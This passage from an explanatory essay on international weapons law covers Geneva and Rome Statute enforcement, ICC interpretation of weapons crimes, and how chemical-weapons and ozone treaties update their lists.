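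Some articles of the Conventions are more precise than others. A state that limits prisoners' mail must let each prisoner send at least two letters and four cards a month, and anyone can check whether it does. The same convention requires states to treat prisoners "humanely" at all times and gives examples of what this forbids, such as mutilation, but it does not define torture.

The drafters provided for outside supervision. Each warring party is supposed to appoint a protecting power, a neutral state that looks after that party's nationals in enemy hands, visits camps and helps to settle disagreements about what the Conventions mean. But the enemy has to accept the appointment, and states have used the system in only a handful of conflicts since 1949, including the Suez crisis of 1956. The ICRC has taken over much of the practical work, including visits to prisoners.

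A warring state can also demand an enquiry into an alleged violation. The two sides must then agree on the procedure, or at least on an umpire to choose one. No warring states are known to have completed such an enquiry. The conference that adopted the Conventions recommended that states agree to take disputes over interpretation to the International Court of Justice, but the Conventions themselves give the Court no jurisdiction.

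The strongest enforcement provision relies on national courts. Each convention lists "grave breaches", such as wilful killing, torture and unlawful deportation. Every party must make these breaches crimes, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another party that will. In principle, this lets judges in any of 196 states decide what "inhuman treatment" means, even if their country had no part in the war. In 1994, a Danish court convicted Refik Šarić of abusing fellow prisoners in a Bosnian camp. Such trials were very rare before the 1990s, and a judgment in one country does not bind courts in another. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, this is still weak delegation, because no common court reconciles the judgments. States did not give a permanent international court power over such crimes until the Rome Statute of 1998.

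### Additional Protocol I

The 1949 Conventions contain little about how armies may fight. Additional Protocol I of 1977 added such rules for international conflicts. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not.

The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, which President Ronald Reagan called "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" in 1987. He objected particularly to provisions that treated some wars of national liberation as international and relaxed the requirements for irregular fighters. *Sources Of The Law Of War*, a US Army course text, also lists US objections to articles on mercenaries, the environment, and dams or nuclear plants. The United States accepts many of the other rules as customary law, so it can choose which parts bind it and how to interpret them.

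The protocol firmly binds its parties, but its central rules are standards. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones. They must take "feasible" precautions to spare civilians, and they must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Suppose a commander can destroy an ammunition depot but expects to kill ten civilians. The protocol sets no acceptable number of deaths. The commander must weigh the expected deaths against the expected military advantage, and anyone who later judges the decision must go by what the commander could have known at the time. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably not give the same relative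 weight to civilian deaths and military advantage. The rule clearly prohibits extreme cases, such as destroying a crowded market to kill one soldier, but leaves a wide range of less extreme cases to the attacker's judgment.

In *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, Ulgen argues that these rules presuppose human judgment, since the duty to take precautions falls on those who "plan or decide" an attack. Ulgen also criticizes American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement allowed attacks on armed men of military age whose behaviour seemed suspicious, even if they were unidentified. The protocol requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States had not accepted that article, and no court had jurisdiction to decide whether it applied as customary law.

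Some parties narrowed the standards when they joined. Britain declared that "feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and that the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. Britain also kept a limited right of reprisal against an enemy that deliberately attacks civilians. That right restores some of the reciprocity that the 1949 Conventions removed.

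Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ulgen points out that this duty begins at the research stage and so involves engineers and programmers as well as lawyers. The United States is not a party to the treaty but has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

Article 36 reviews are weak because the state that wants the weapon carries them out. It need not disclose the result, and only a minority of parties are known to have a standing procedure. Falkenhayn apparently checked whether gas weapons were legal, which was in effect a review of this kind, and the check raised no doubts. A conscientious state can use Article 36 to stop an illegal weapon early, but other states cannot easily find out whether a review took place.

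Article 90 of Additional Protocol I comes closest to delegation. It created the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, whose fifteen members can enquire into alleged grave breaches and other serious violations. The commission needs the consent of the states concerned, which they can give in advance or case by case. Fewer than half of the protocol's parties have accepted the commission's authority in advance, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, called for an enquiry. The commission offered its services, but the United States and Afghanistan did not consent.

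The commission has existed since 1991 but did not carry out its first investigation until 2017, when it examined an explosion that had killed a paramedic on a patrol of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in eastern Ukraine. It did so at that organization's request, under a separate arrangement outside the usual Article 90 procedure. Even in an ordinary enquiry, the commission may publish its findings only if all the warring parties ask it to. Its task is to establish facts, so it could report that a strike killed forty people without settling whether that number was excessive.

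### The Red Cross as interpreter

The ICRC has no power to rule on disputes, but its interpretations carry more weight than anyone else's. In the 1950s its staff, some of whom had worked on the drafts, wrote commentaries explaining each article of the Conventions. The ICRC published another on the additional protocols in 1987, and since 2016 it has been replacing the originals with updated versions. The updated commentary on the fourth Convention, which protects civilians, appeared in 2025 after five years of research and consultation. Henckaerts's *Protecting civilians in good faith* presents it as a consolidation of seven decades of practice and court decisions. The ICRC's own introduction, also titled *Protecting civilians in good faith*, lists military lawyers among its intended readers.

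The commentaries matter because they often give the most detailed interpretation available to someone applying a vague article. Courts cite them, and *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, treats the newest as authoritative. But states never voted on them, so a commentary is only as persuasive as its evidence about the text and the parties' practice.

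The sharpest disagreement is over the first article of all four Conventions, in which states promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for them. Nobody disputes that a government must control its own forces. The ICRC, in its updated commentaries, maintains that every party must also do what it reasonably can to stop other states and armed groups from violating the Conventions. Under that reading, a state that supplies weapons to a warring ally would have a legal duty to use its influence to stop the ally's violations. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, rejected this "expansive interpretation" but said that the United States often did such things as policy. The International Court of Justice has taken a view closer to the ICRC's in advisory opinions, which do not bind states.

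A similar argument followed the ICRC's study of customary law. The ICRC (1995) agreed to work out which rules apply where treaties are silent or do not bind the states at war, and ten years later it published 161 rules. The American government replied in 2006 that the study relied too heavily on military manuals and UN resolutions and too little on what armies do. The objection matters most for states that have stayed out of treaties, because the study's customary rules would bind them to many of the same duties.

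Expanding bullets are one example. The study treats the ban on them as customary law, but the US Defense Department argued in its 2015 law of war manual that widespread police use shows that states do not regard such bullets as inherently inhumane. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes* replies that police cartridges usually carry less energy than military rifle rounds and cause less severe wounds.

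In November 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told governments in Geneva, "We don't need stricter rules" (Arab News, *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses*). She asked instead for political commitment to the existing ones. By then 127 states had joined an initiative to strengthen respect for the law, and more than 160 had taken part in its discussions. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced the resulting guidance, which covers matters such as how armies should refer to the enemy and to civilians. Commitment would help where the law is clear, as with the killing of prisoners. It would help less with proportionality, where two governments acting in good faith can still disagree about whether an attack was lawful.

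## How does the Rome Statute let a court interpret prohibitions?

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court, whose judges decide many of the questions of meaning that the Geneva treaties left mostly to governments. The permanent court opened at The Hague in 2002. It tries people rather than states for four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity (such as murder in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians), war crimes and aggression.

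Several of the Statute's war crimes repeat older prohibitions, but the Statute makes individuals criminally liable for breaches. A state that broke the Hague Regulations owed compensation at most. Under the Statute, an officer who orders the use of poison can go to prison, and so can a president, because holding office gives no immunity before the Court. Member states must help fund the Court, give it evidence and arrest suspects.

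### Joining, opting out and leaving

The Statute does not allow reservations, whereas many governments used reservations to the Gas Protocol to keep the right to retaliate with gas.

Article 124 lets a new member refuse, for seven years, the Court's power over war crimes by its nationals or on its territory, as Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Amendments to the Rome Statute* explains. France and Colombia used this option early on. Ukraine, already at war with Russia, invoked it for its own nationals when it ratified in 2024. Member states voted in 2015 to delete the article, and the ICC's consolidated text, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021), omits it. But the deletion takes effect only a year after seven-eighths of the members have accepted it, according to the United Nations. Fewer than the required 110 of the present 125 have done so, so a new member can still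 opt out.

The Court can also try people whose governments never joined. It has jurisdiction if the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national. A non-member can accept jurisdiction over a particular crime, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation anywhere in the world. The Court can therefore try a Russian officer suspected of a war crime in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member.

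The United States has always rejected the Court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states. "Americans never signed up for this," the State Department declared in July 2026, according to Africanews' *'Threat to US sovereignty'* (2026). The objection draws on the rule that a treaty creates no duties for outsiders without their consent. Defenders of the Court answer that the Statute puts no duty on the United States, because any country may already try a foreigner for a crime on its soil, and a member state lets the Court do so instead. That answer is convincing for a soldier who murders a prisoner, but less so for an official who carried out government policy, because a verdict on the official comes close to a verdict on a state that never accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

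States gave the objection more weight when they defined aggression in 2010. The Court cannot prosecute aggression by a non-member's nationals unless the Security Council refers the case, and even a member may opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over this crime.

A member can leave on a year's notice, but it keeps the obligations it incurred before leaving, and the Court can finish matters already before it. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. The judges authorised an investigation of Burundi two days before its exit took effect. In 2025 the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, to face charges of murder allegedly committed while the country was a member.

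Seven more states gave notice of withdrawal in 2026. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali did so in June, Chad and Venezuela in July, and Nauru and Tajikistan later in the year. Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) put the membership at 125 in November, including these seven. If all seven withdraw and no state joins, 118 members will remain at the end of 2027.

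Their reasons differ. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Burkina Faso* (2026), Burkina Faso calls the Court "a selective and politicized tool". Chad argued in its notice (United Nations, 2026) that African courts can now try such crimes themselves, and pointed to the trial of its former president Hissène Habré. American pressure also played a part. Washington launched a campaign that July to persuade members to leave, and Chad's foreign minister described a call on 23 July in which a US official asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Chad announced its departure four days later, as The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports. In March 2026 judges found that Tajikistan should have arrested Vladimir Putin during a visit, though Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) notes that no official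 statement links that finding to the withdrawal.

Hungary gave notice of its withdrawal from the Rome Statute in June 2025 under Viktor Orbán, but the next government cancelled the notice on 29 May 2026, four days before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

Leaving the Rome Statute frees a government from the Court much more than from the prohibitions. After June 2027, Mali will still be bound by the Geneva Conventions and customary law, but it will no longer have to accept the Court's interpretation of them for events on its territory, unless the Security Council refers the case.

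### Definitions for a criminal trial

The Rome Statute defines war crimes precisely because a person who may go to prison has a stronger claim to clear warning than a government does. Article 8 originally set out the war crimes in fifty clauses. Eight repeat the grave breaches in the Geneva Conventions, and others tighten looser rules. For example, Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive". The Statute makes it a crime only if the attacker knew that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. A commander who expects to kill ten civilians at an ammunition depot may therefore breach the protocol without committing a crime, if reasonable people could disagree about the balance.

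The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), a companion document to the Statute, breaks each offence into the facts a prosecutor must prove. The Assembly of States Parties, the regular meeting of member governments, adopts and amends it by a two-thirds majority. Under its introduction, the elements "shall assist the Court", so judges must consult them but may depart from them if the Statute requires it.

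Article 22 requires judges to construe each definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy, and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. The Martens Clause, by contrast, offers protection where no written rule applies. If the definition does not cover an act, the Court must acquit, but Article 22 preserves the possibility that other international law forbids the act.

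The United States had pressed for exact definitions to limit the judges' authority, as Bradley and Kelley describe. It had more to fear from that authority than most states did because it kept troops in many countries. The American delegation also proposed the Elements of Crimes and wanted them to bind the judges, but other governments would agree to them only as an aid. The United States voted against the Statute anyway. It signed in 2000 but told the United Nations in 2002 that it did not intend to ratify. Precision may have reassured other governments, but the United States, which had pressed hardest for it, objected to the Court's jurisdiction, and more exact definitions could not resolve that objection.

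### What the judges decide and what states kept

The member states elect the Court's eighteen judges, who settle any dispute about its judicial functions, including whether it has jurisdiction over a case. The prosecutor can start an investigation without a request from any government if a panel of judges authorises it.

Article 21 lists, in order, the sources that judges may use. Judges begin with the Statute, the Elements of Crimes and the Court's rules of procedure. Where appropriate, they then turn to other treaties and to international law in general, including the law of armed conflict, which lets them consult the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations. If those sources do not answer the question, judges may draw general principles from the world's national legal systems. They may follow the Court's earlier decisions but do not have to. Their conclusions must be consistent with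 internationally recognized human rights.

States still kept considerable control. The Court must turn away a case that a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting, although the judges decide whether the effort is genuine. The Security Council can suspend an investigation or prosecution for renewable periods of twelve months. If two members disagree about a part of the treaty that does not concern the Court's judicial work, the dispute goes to the Assembly, which may recommend taking it to the International Court of Justice. Only states, not judges, can create new crimes, by amending the Statute.

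### Poison, gas and bullets

Three of the original weapons clauses take wording from earlier treaties. The ban on "poison or poisoned weapons" comes from Article 23(a) of the Hague Regulations, and the clause on expanding bullets follows the 1899 declaration almost word for word. The gas clause repeats the 1925 Protocol's wording on asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The drafters left out the Protocol's ban on bacteriological warfare.

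The Elements of Crimes give these old terms a test that the treaties lacked. Under Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xviii) Employing asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*, a gas counts only if it would normally kill people or seriously harm their health by asphyxiating or poisoning them. The poison offence has a similar test, which the Assembly of States Parties' *Amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* applies to any harmful solid, liquid or gas. Pillet's argument that poison meant only liquids and solids would therefore fail, as would the German argument about cylinders, and the chlorine used at Ypres would meet both tests.

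Tear gas used in the open air normally drives people off without killing or seriously injuring them, so a soldier who fires it there probably does not commit this crime, even where the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use. Firing a tear gas grenade into a sealed bunker might meet the test. For criminal trials, the Elements thus give a narrow answer to much of the dispute over "other" and *similaires* that states had failed to settle since 1925.

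Lawyers still dispute whether the gas clause covers modern chemical and biological weapons. Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2015) argues that it does not. Negotiators dropped explicit bans on these weapons because some states would not accept them without a ban on nuclear weapons, which mostly wealthy countries possessed. In 2010 Belgium tried to add a ban on chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that some members thought the Statute did not have one. The international lawyer Dapo Akande replies that the clause's wording plainly covers most, if not all, of these weapons.

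For chemical weapons, Akande has the better argument. A nerve agent is a toxic gas or an analogous liquid on any ordinary reading, and a judge should not turn to the drafting history when the text is clear. It is less clear that the gas phrase covers biological weapons. The 1925 Protocol named bacteriological warfare separately from gases and analogous materials, so its drafters evidently did not think the phrase already included germs. Article 22 requires a court to resolve such doubt in favour of the accused.

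Radiation raises a similar question because it harms the body much as a poison does. The International Court of Justice addressed the older treaties in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. In a passage that Case Matrix Network quotes, it found that states had understood the terms "in their ordinary sense" as covering weapons whose prime or exclusive effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had not treated them as referring to nuclear weapons. The opinion does not bind the judges of the International Criminal Court, but Article 21 lets them consult the same body of law, and Article 22 would make it hard for them to read the terms more widely.

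When the Statute was adopted in 1998, these three weapons crimes applied only to wars between states. A government that gassed its own rebels might be guilty of murder or of attacking civilians, but not of a weapons crime. The drafters thus kept the gap in the 1925 Protocol that had left Iraq's Kurdish villages unprotected. A 2010 amendment extended the three crimes to civil wars, for states that accept it. New Zealand attached a statement, which the United Nations records, that the ban on expanding bullets does not cover police or troops who use them in law enforcement to avoid injuring bystanders. The Statute allows nothing closer to a reservation, and the judges need not agree with the statement.

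### The clause with an empty annex

The Statute also contains the old standard against weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and adds weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate". This clause covers a weapon only if it is already the subject of a comprehensive prohibition and states have listed it in an annex to the Statute by amendment. Without these conditions, it would appear to be the most powerful weapons clause in Article 8, because it names no technology.

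States have not adopted an annex, so no one can be convicted under the clause, and the Elements of Crimes leave its elements for states to draft later. A prosecutor who thinks that a new weapon causes unnecessary suffering cannot bring a charge under the clause, but could still charge a commander who aimed the weapon at civilians, since that is a crime whatever the weapon.

Negotiators set the conditions because they worried about delegating interpretation to judges. Article 23(e) of the Hague Regulations left each army to decide what suffering was unnecessary. Letting judges apply the same phrase would have allowed them to outlaw weapons that governments still held, including nuclear weapons, so the negotiators kept the phrase but did not give judges the power to apply it.

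### New crimes for a few states

Since the general clause does not work, states have added weapons one at a time. In 2017 the Assembly adopted amendments that add three more war crimes. One covers weapons that use biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", which ends the doubt about germs for the states that accept it. Another covers weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The third covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

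That last phrase avoids the weakness of the 1899 gas declaration, which covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. States had already written it into a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. It is still precise enough to exclude many weapons, such as a laser that dazzles temporarily or one designed to destroy sensors.

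Few states have accepted the new crimes:

- For biological weapons, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* listed 27 states in May 2026.
- For undetectable fragments, the United Nations' *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* listed 25 in March.
- For blinding lasers, lagen.nu's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* gave 28 in July.

The United Nations' *Poland* (2026) and two companion notices record that Poland accepted all three amendments that July. They will bind Poland from July 2027, but each has the support of less than a quarter of the Court's members.

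The low numbers matter because, as the American Society of International Law explains, crimes added by amendment do not apply to the nationals or the territory of a member that has not accepted them. Suppose country A has accepted the laser amendment and country B, also a member, has not. If a soldier from B blinds people in A with a laser, the Court cannot try the soldier for that crime. Now suppose the soldier comes from country C, which never joined the Court. Read literally, the exemption in Article 121 protects only members, so the Court could try C's soldier on the ordinary ground that the crime took place in A. On that reading, a country that joined the Court but did not accept the amendment would have more protection for its soldiers against this charge than a country that never joined.

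### A judgment on a disputed meaning

The Court seems never to have tried anyone for using a forbidden weapon, so the best example of how it interprets prohibitions comes from another war crime. Bosco Ntaganda commanded a militia in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2002 and 2003. Prosecutors charged him with crimes including the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers in his own militia. His lawyers argued that these could not be war crimes, because the laws of war protect civilians and the enemy, not a force's own members.

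The text of Article 8 gives some support for limiting who can be a victim of rape as a war crime in a civil war. It lists rape and sexual slavery, and then any other sexual violence "also constituting a serious violation" of common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and protects people who take no active part in the fighting. If "also" means that rape must violate common Article 3 too, the victims must be people whom that article protects.

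The Appeals Chamber rejected the argument in June 2017. It found nothing in the definition of rape or sexual slavery that limited who the victim could be. Because Article 8 refers to crimes "within the established framework of international law", it also looked for a limit in the wider law of war. It found no general rule that excludes fighters from protection against their own side, and noted that the Geneva Conventions protect wounded soldiers whichever side holds them. The charges stood, and the Court convicted Ntaganda in 2019 and sentenced him to thirty years.

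Some scholars objected that the judges had found a crime where the law of war had none. Article 22's rule of strict construction limits the Court's discretion by resolving ambiguities in favour of the accused, but the judges decide whether an ambiguity exists, so the rule did not help Ntaganda. Unlike the disputes over chlorine and tear gas, the argument in his case ended. His lawyers made a plausible case about the wording, judges whom neither side controlled ruled on it, and the trial went on under the judges' reading.

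### Hague, Geneva and Rome compared

The scores below rate the texts and their current legal status, not how well states have obeyed them. Another reader could reasonably score several of the texts one step higher or lower.

| Instrument | Binding force | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declarations, 1899 and 1907 | Moderate: a firm promise that lapses when a non-party joins the war | High: exact wording, which left gaps such as gas from cylinders | Very low: the Dutch government keeps the ratifications |
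| Hague Regulations, 1907 | High: they now bind all states as custom | Low to moderate: a few specific bans beside "unnecessary suffering" | Very low: arbitration only if both sides agree |
| Gas Protocol, 1925 | High: now custom, though some reservations survive | Moderate: wide wording, with "other" and "analogous" in dispute | Low: the UN can investigate use but cannot interpret the text |
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | High: duties apply "in all circumstances", and no state can leave in mid-war | Moderate: exact on prisoners' mail, general on humane treatment | Low: national courts can try grave breaches, with no common court |
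| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | High for its parties, some of which narrowed its terms | Low to moderate: "feasible" and "excessive" depend on the case | Low: a fact-finding commission that needs consent |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | High: no reservations and a duty to arrest, but new crimes bind only states that accept them | High: listed crimes, Elements and strict construction | High: a standing court interprets the crimes and rules on its own jurisdiction |

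## How do prohibitions keep up with new technology?

A weapons ban starts to become outdated as soon as states agree on its wording. The 1899 gas declaration failed after sixteen years because an army spread gas in a way the drafters had not foreseen. Members of the Rome Statute have had to add new weapons one amendment at a time, and most members have not accepted the amendments. Other treaties handle change better. Some ban a purpose, so they also cover future inventions. Others make the text easier to update, or let the parties agree later on what the old words mean.

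### Banning a purpose

Chlorine killed soldiers at Ypres, but it also disinfects drinking water, so no government would agree to ban it outright. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handle such substances with the general purpose criterion, which bans a whole class of things except where a state holds them for permitted purposes.

Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, applies the criterion in three steps. First, a substance is a toxic chemical if its chemical action can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin. Second, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons,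 military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Third, the types and quantities must fit the purpose. A waterworks may therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts chlorine into a bomb has a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention works in much the same way. A state may make or keep biological agents and toxins only in kinds and amounts justified for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. Zanders points out that treaties drafted like this cover all future discoveries in their fields.

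A 2026 dispute over epibatidine, a toxin from the skin of South American frogs, showed how the criterion works on a substance that no treaty names. That February, five European governments announced that laboratories had found the toxin in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. They told the OPCW that Russia had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Lawless, in *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*.

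Russia denied the poisoning. Gazeta.ru's *Россия отвергла обвинения в отравлении Навального* (2026) reports that its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, also argued that the OPCW could not discuss the case because toxins such as epibatidine fall under the biological treaty. The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not support this, and both treaties cover epibatidine. A toxin is a chemical, the convention's definition applies regardless of origin, and its list of the most dangerous chemicals includes two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

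The intended use of a substance is much harder to prove. A toxicologist quoted in Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* says epibatidine is about 200 times as strong as morphine, and chemists have studied it as a possible painkiller. A laboratory may lawfully keep a small amount for that research, which would be enough to kill one prisoner. The quantity test would expose a factory making tonnes of nerve agent, but it cannot distinguish a pain researcher from a poisoner. For a single murder, "everything hinges on intent", as Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* puts it.

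States that accept the general purpose criterion can no longer defend a new substance by saying that nobody had banned it by name, and they have to be able to justify what they hold. But the list of permitted purposes can itself leave a gap. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement. The OPCW's members did not decide until 2021, by majority vote, that spraying drugs of this kind is inconsistent with law enforcement. The criterion had covered the gas all along, but the members took nineteen years to settle how far the law enforcement exception went.

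### Changing a list by a lighter procedure

Inspectors cannot check every chemist's intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists specific chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have peaceful uses, with the most common commercial ones in Schedule 3. States must declare activities involving listed chemicals above certain amounts and accept inspections.

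The ban covers more than the listed chemicals. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A state that uses an unlisted poison as a weapon breaks the treaty, but routine inspections may never include the laboratory that made it.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change from 1997, when the treaty took effect, until 2020, although Western governments knew by the 1990s that Soviet chemists had developed a new group of nerve agents called Novichoks. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments kept the agents off the list because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new poison. Any public list of dangerous things has this problem, because the people it is meant to restrain can also read it.

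In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The general purpose criterion already made the attack illegal, but states now wanted to bring Novichoks under the inspection rules.

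An ordinary amendment to the convention would have been slow and easy to stop. It needs a special conference, a majority of all parties with no state voting against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a shorter route for changes to the schedules:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it.
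2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
3. The Executive Council, a body of 41 elected member states, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it.
4. The recommendation becomes final unless a party objects within another 90 days.
5. If a party objects, the annual conference of all parties decides. It seeks consensus but can settle the matter by a two-thirds vote.
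6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, and nobody has to ratify it.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the dispute that followed. The Executive Council endorsed the proposal in January 2019, and Russia dissociated itself from the decision without opposing it. Russia had submitted a rival package of five items, which the council rejected in February because its members could not agree that one item met the criteria for Schedule 1. In April, Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's.

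Both proposals therefore went to the annual conference. Russia first tried to merge them, but the Western sponsors refused. Russia then dropped the disputed item, and in November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, twenty-seven months after the Salisbury attack.

Russia's objection delayed the Novichok listing but could not prevent it. Russia also gained from the delay, because its package included carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War. The final list contained chemicals from both countries' old weapons programmes.

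The two sides also disagreed about how broad each entry should be. The Western text described families of molecules with side chains of up to ten carbon atoms, and one such family has about 300 billion possible members by Kelle's count. Russia's version of the same families covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broad version would include substances of fairly low toxicity, which may well be true. But a chemist could get around the narrow version by making a side chain one carbon atom longer. The conference kept the broad families and listed Russia's molecules as examples of them.

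Even the wide entries left a gap. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the changes took effect, someone poisoned Navalny for the first time. The OPCW found that the nerve agent combined features of two new Schedule 1 entries but belonged to neither. One of these entries covered only a single molecule, and Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended in April that states widen it to a whole family. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

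A state can also use the delay before a change takes effect. The Soviet Union reportedly developed Novichoks at an institute in Shikhany, and Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. Parties do not have to declare facilities they dismantled before June 2020, so a completed demolition would have spared Russia from declaring this one.

In this system, precise wording makes inspection possible, and the OPCW keeps the wording up to date. States give up their individual veto over additions to the list, though not over the definition of a chemical weapon. The procedure also needs a working organisation. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Director-General asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December because member states had left about a quarter of the year's budget unpaid. In the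 Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain warned that new technologies, including AI, could change the chemical threat. If new poisons appear faster, the listing procedure, which took twenty months from proposal to effect, will fall further behind.

### Adjusting limits by a vote that binds everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Unlike most weapons treaties, it allows a majority to tighten the duties of a state that voted against the change.

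The parties to the *Montreal Protocol* regularly assess the scientific, technical and economic evidence, and on that basis may adjust the limits and deadlines for producing and consuming each listed chemical. Under Article 2(9), the secretariat must send out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, by a two-thirds majority. The decision is "binding on all Parties", according to the article as quoted in a note to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. It normally takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, sends official notice.

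At a meeting in Vienna in December 1995, the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as less harmful replacements for older refrigerants. In a small change to the formula that caps consumption, the UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight". No parliament had to approve the new figure, which bound all parties from 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

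States accepted this power partly because they kept safeguards. The original protocol required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the largest users. A 1990 amendment agreed in London (reproduced by UNEP) replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties, so neither group can outvote the other. In practice, the parties seem to have always reached consensus. A state that cannot accept an adjustment can withdraw from the protocol on a year's notice.

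This power of adjustment applies only to chemicals that the protocol already lists. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. When industry moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate, the protocol had no limits on them to adjust, so the parties negotiated the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The amendment, as published by the Government of Canada, also lets the parties adjust the figures that rate each gas's effect on the climate.

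Abbott and colleagues score the Montreal Protocol low on delegation, which fits its lack of a court. The score fits less well if, as Bradley and Kelley argue, a meeting of the parties can hold delegated authority, because the Protocol's meeting can impose new duties on members that voted against them. States have given it this power only over numbers and dates, in a field where experts report before the parties decide. They would be harder to persuade to accept the same arrangement for weapons, because a government outvoted on a weapon may think it has lost part of its defence, whereas one outvoted on refrigerants faces higher costs.

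### Adding protocols to a framework treaty

The main text of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contains almost no prohibitions. It has general clauses on matters such as joining, amending and leaving the treaty. The convention's five protocols each cover one kind of weapon or hazard: undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

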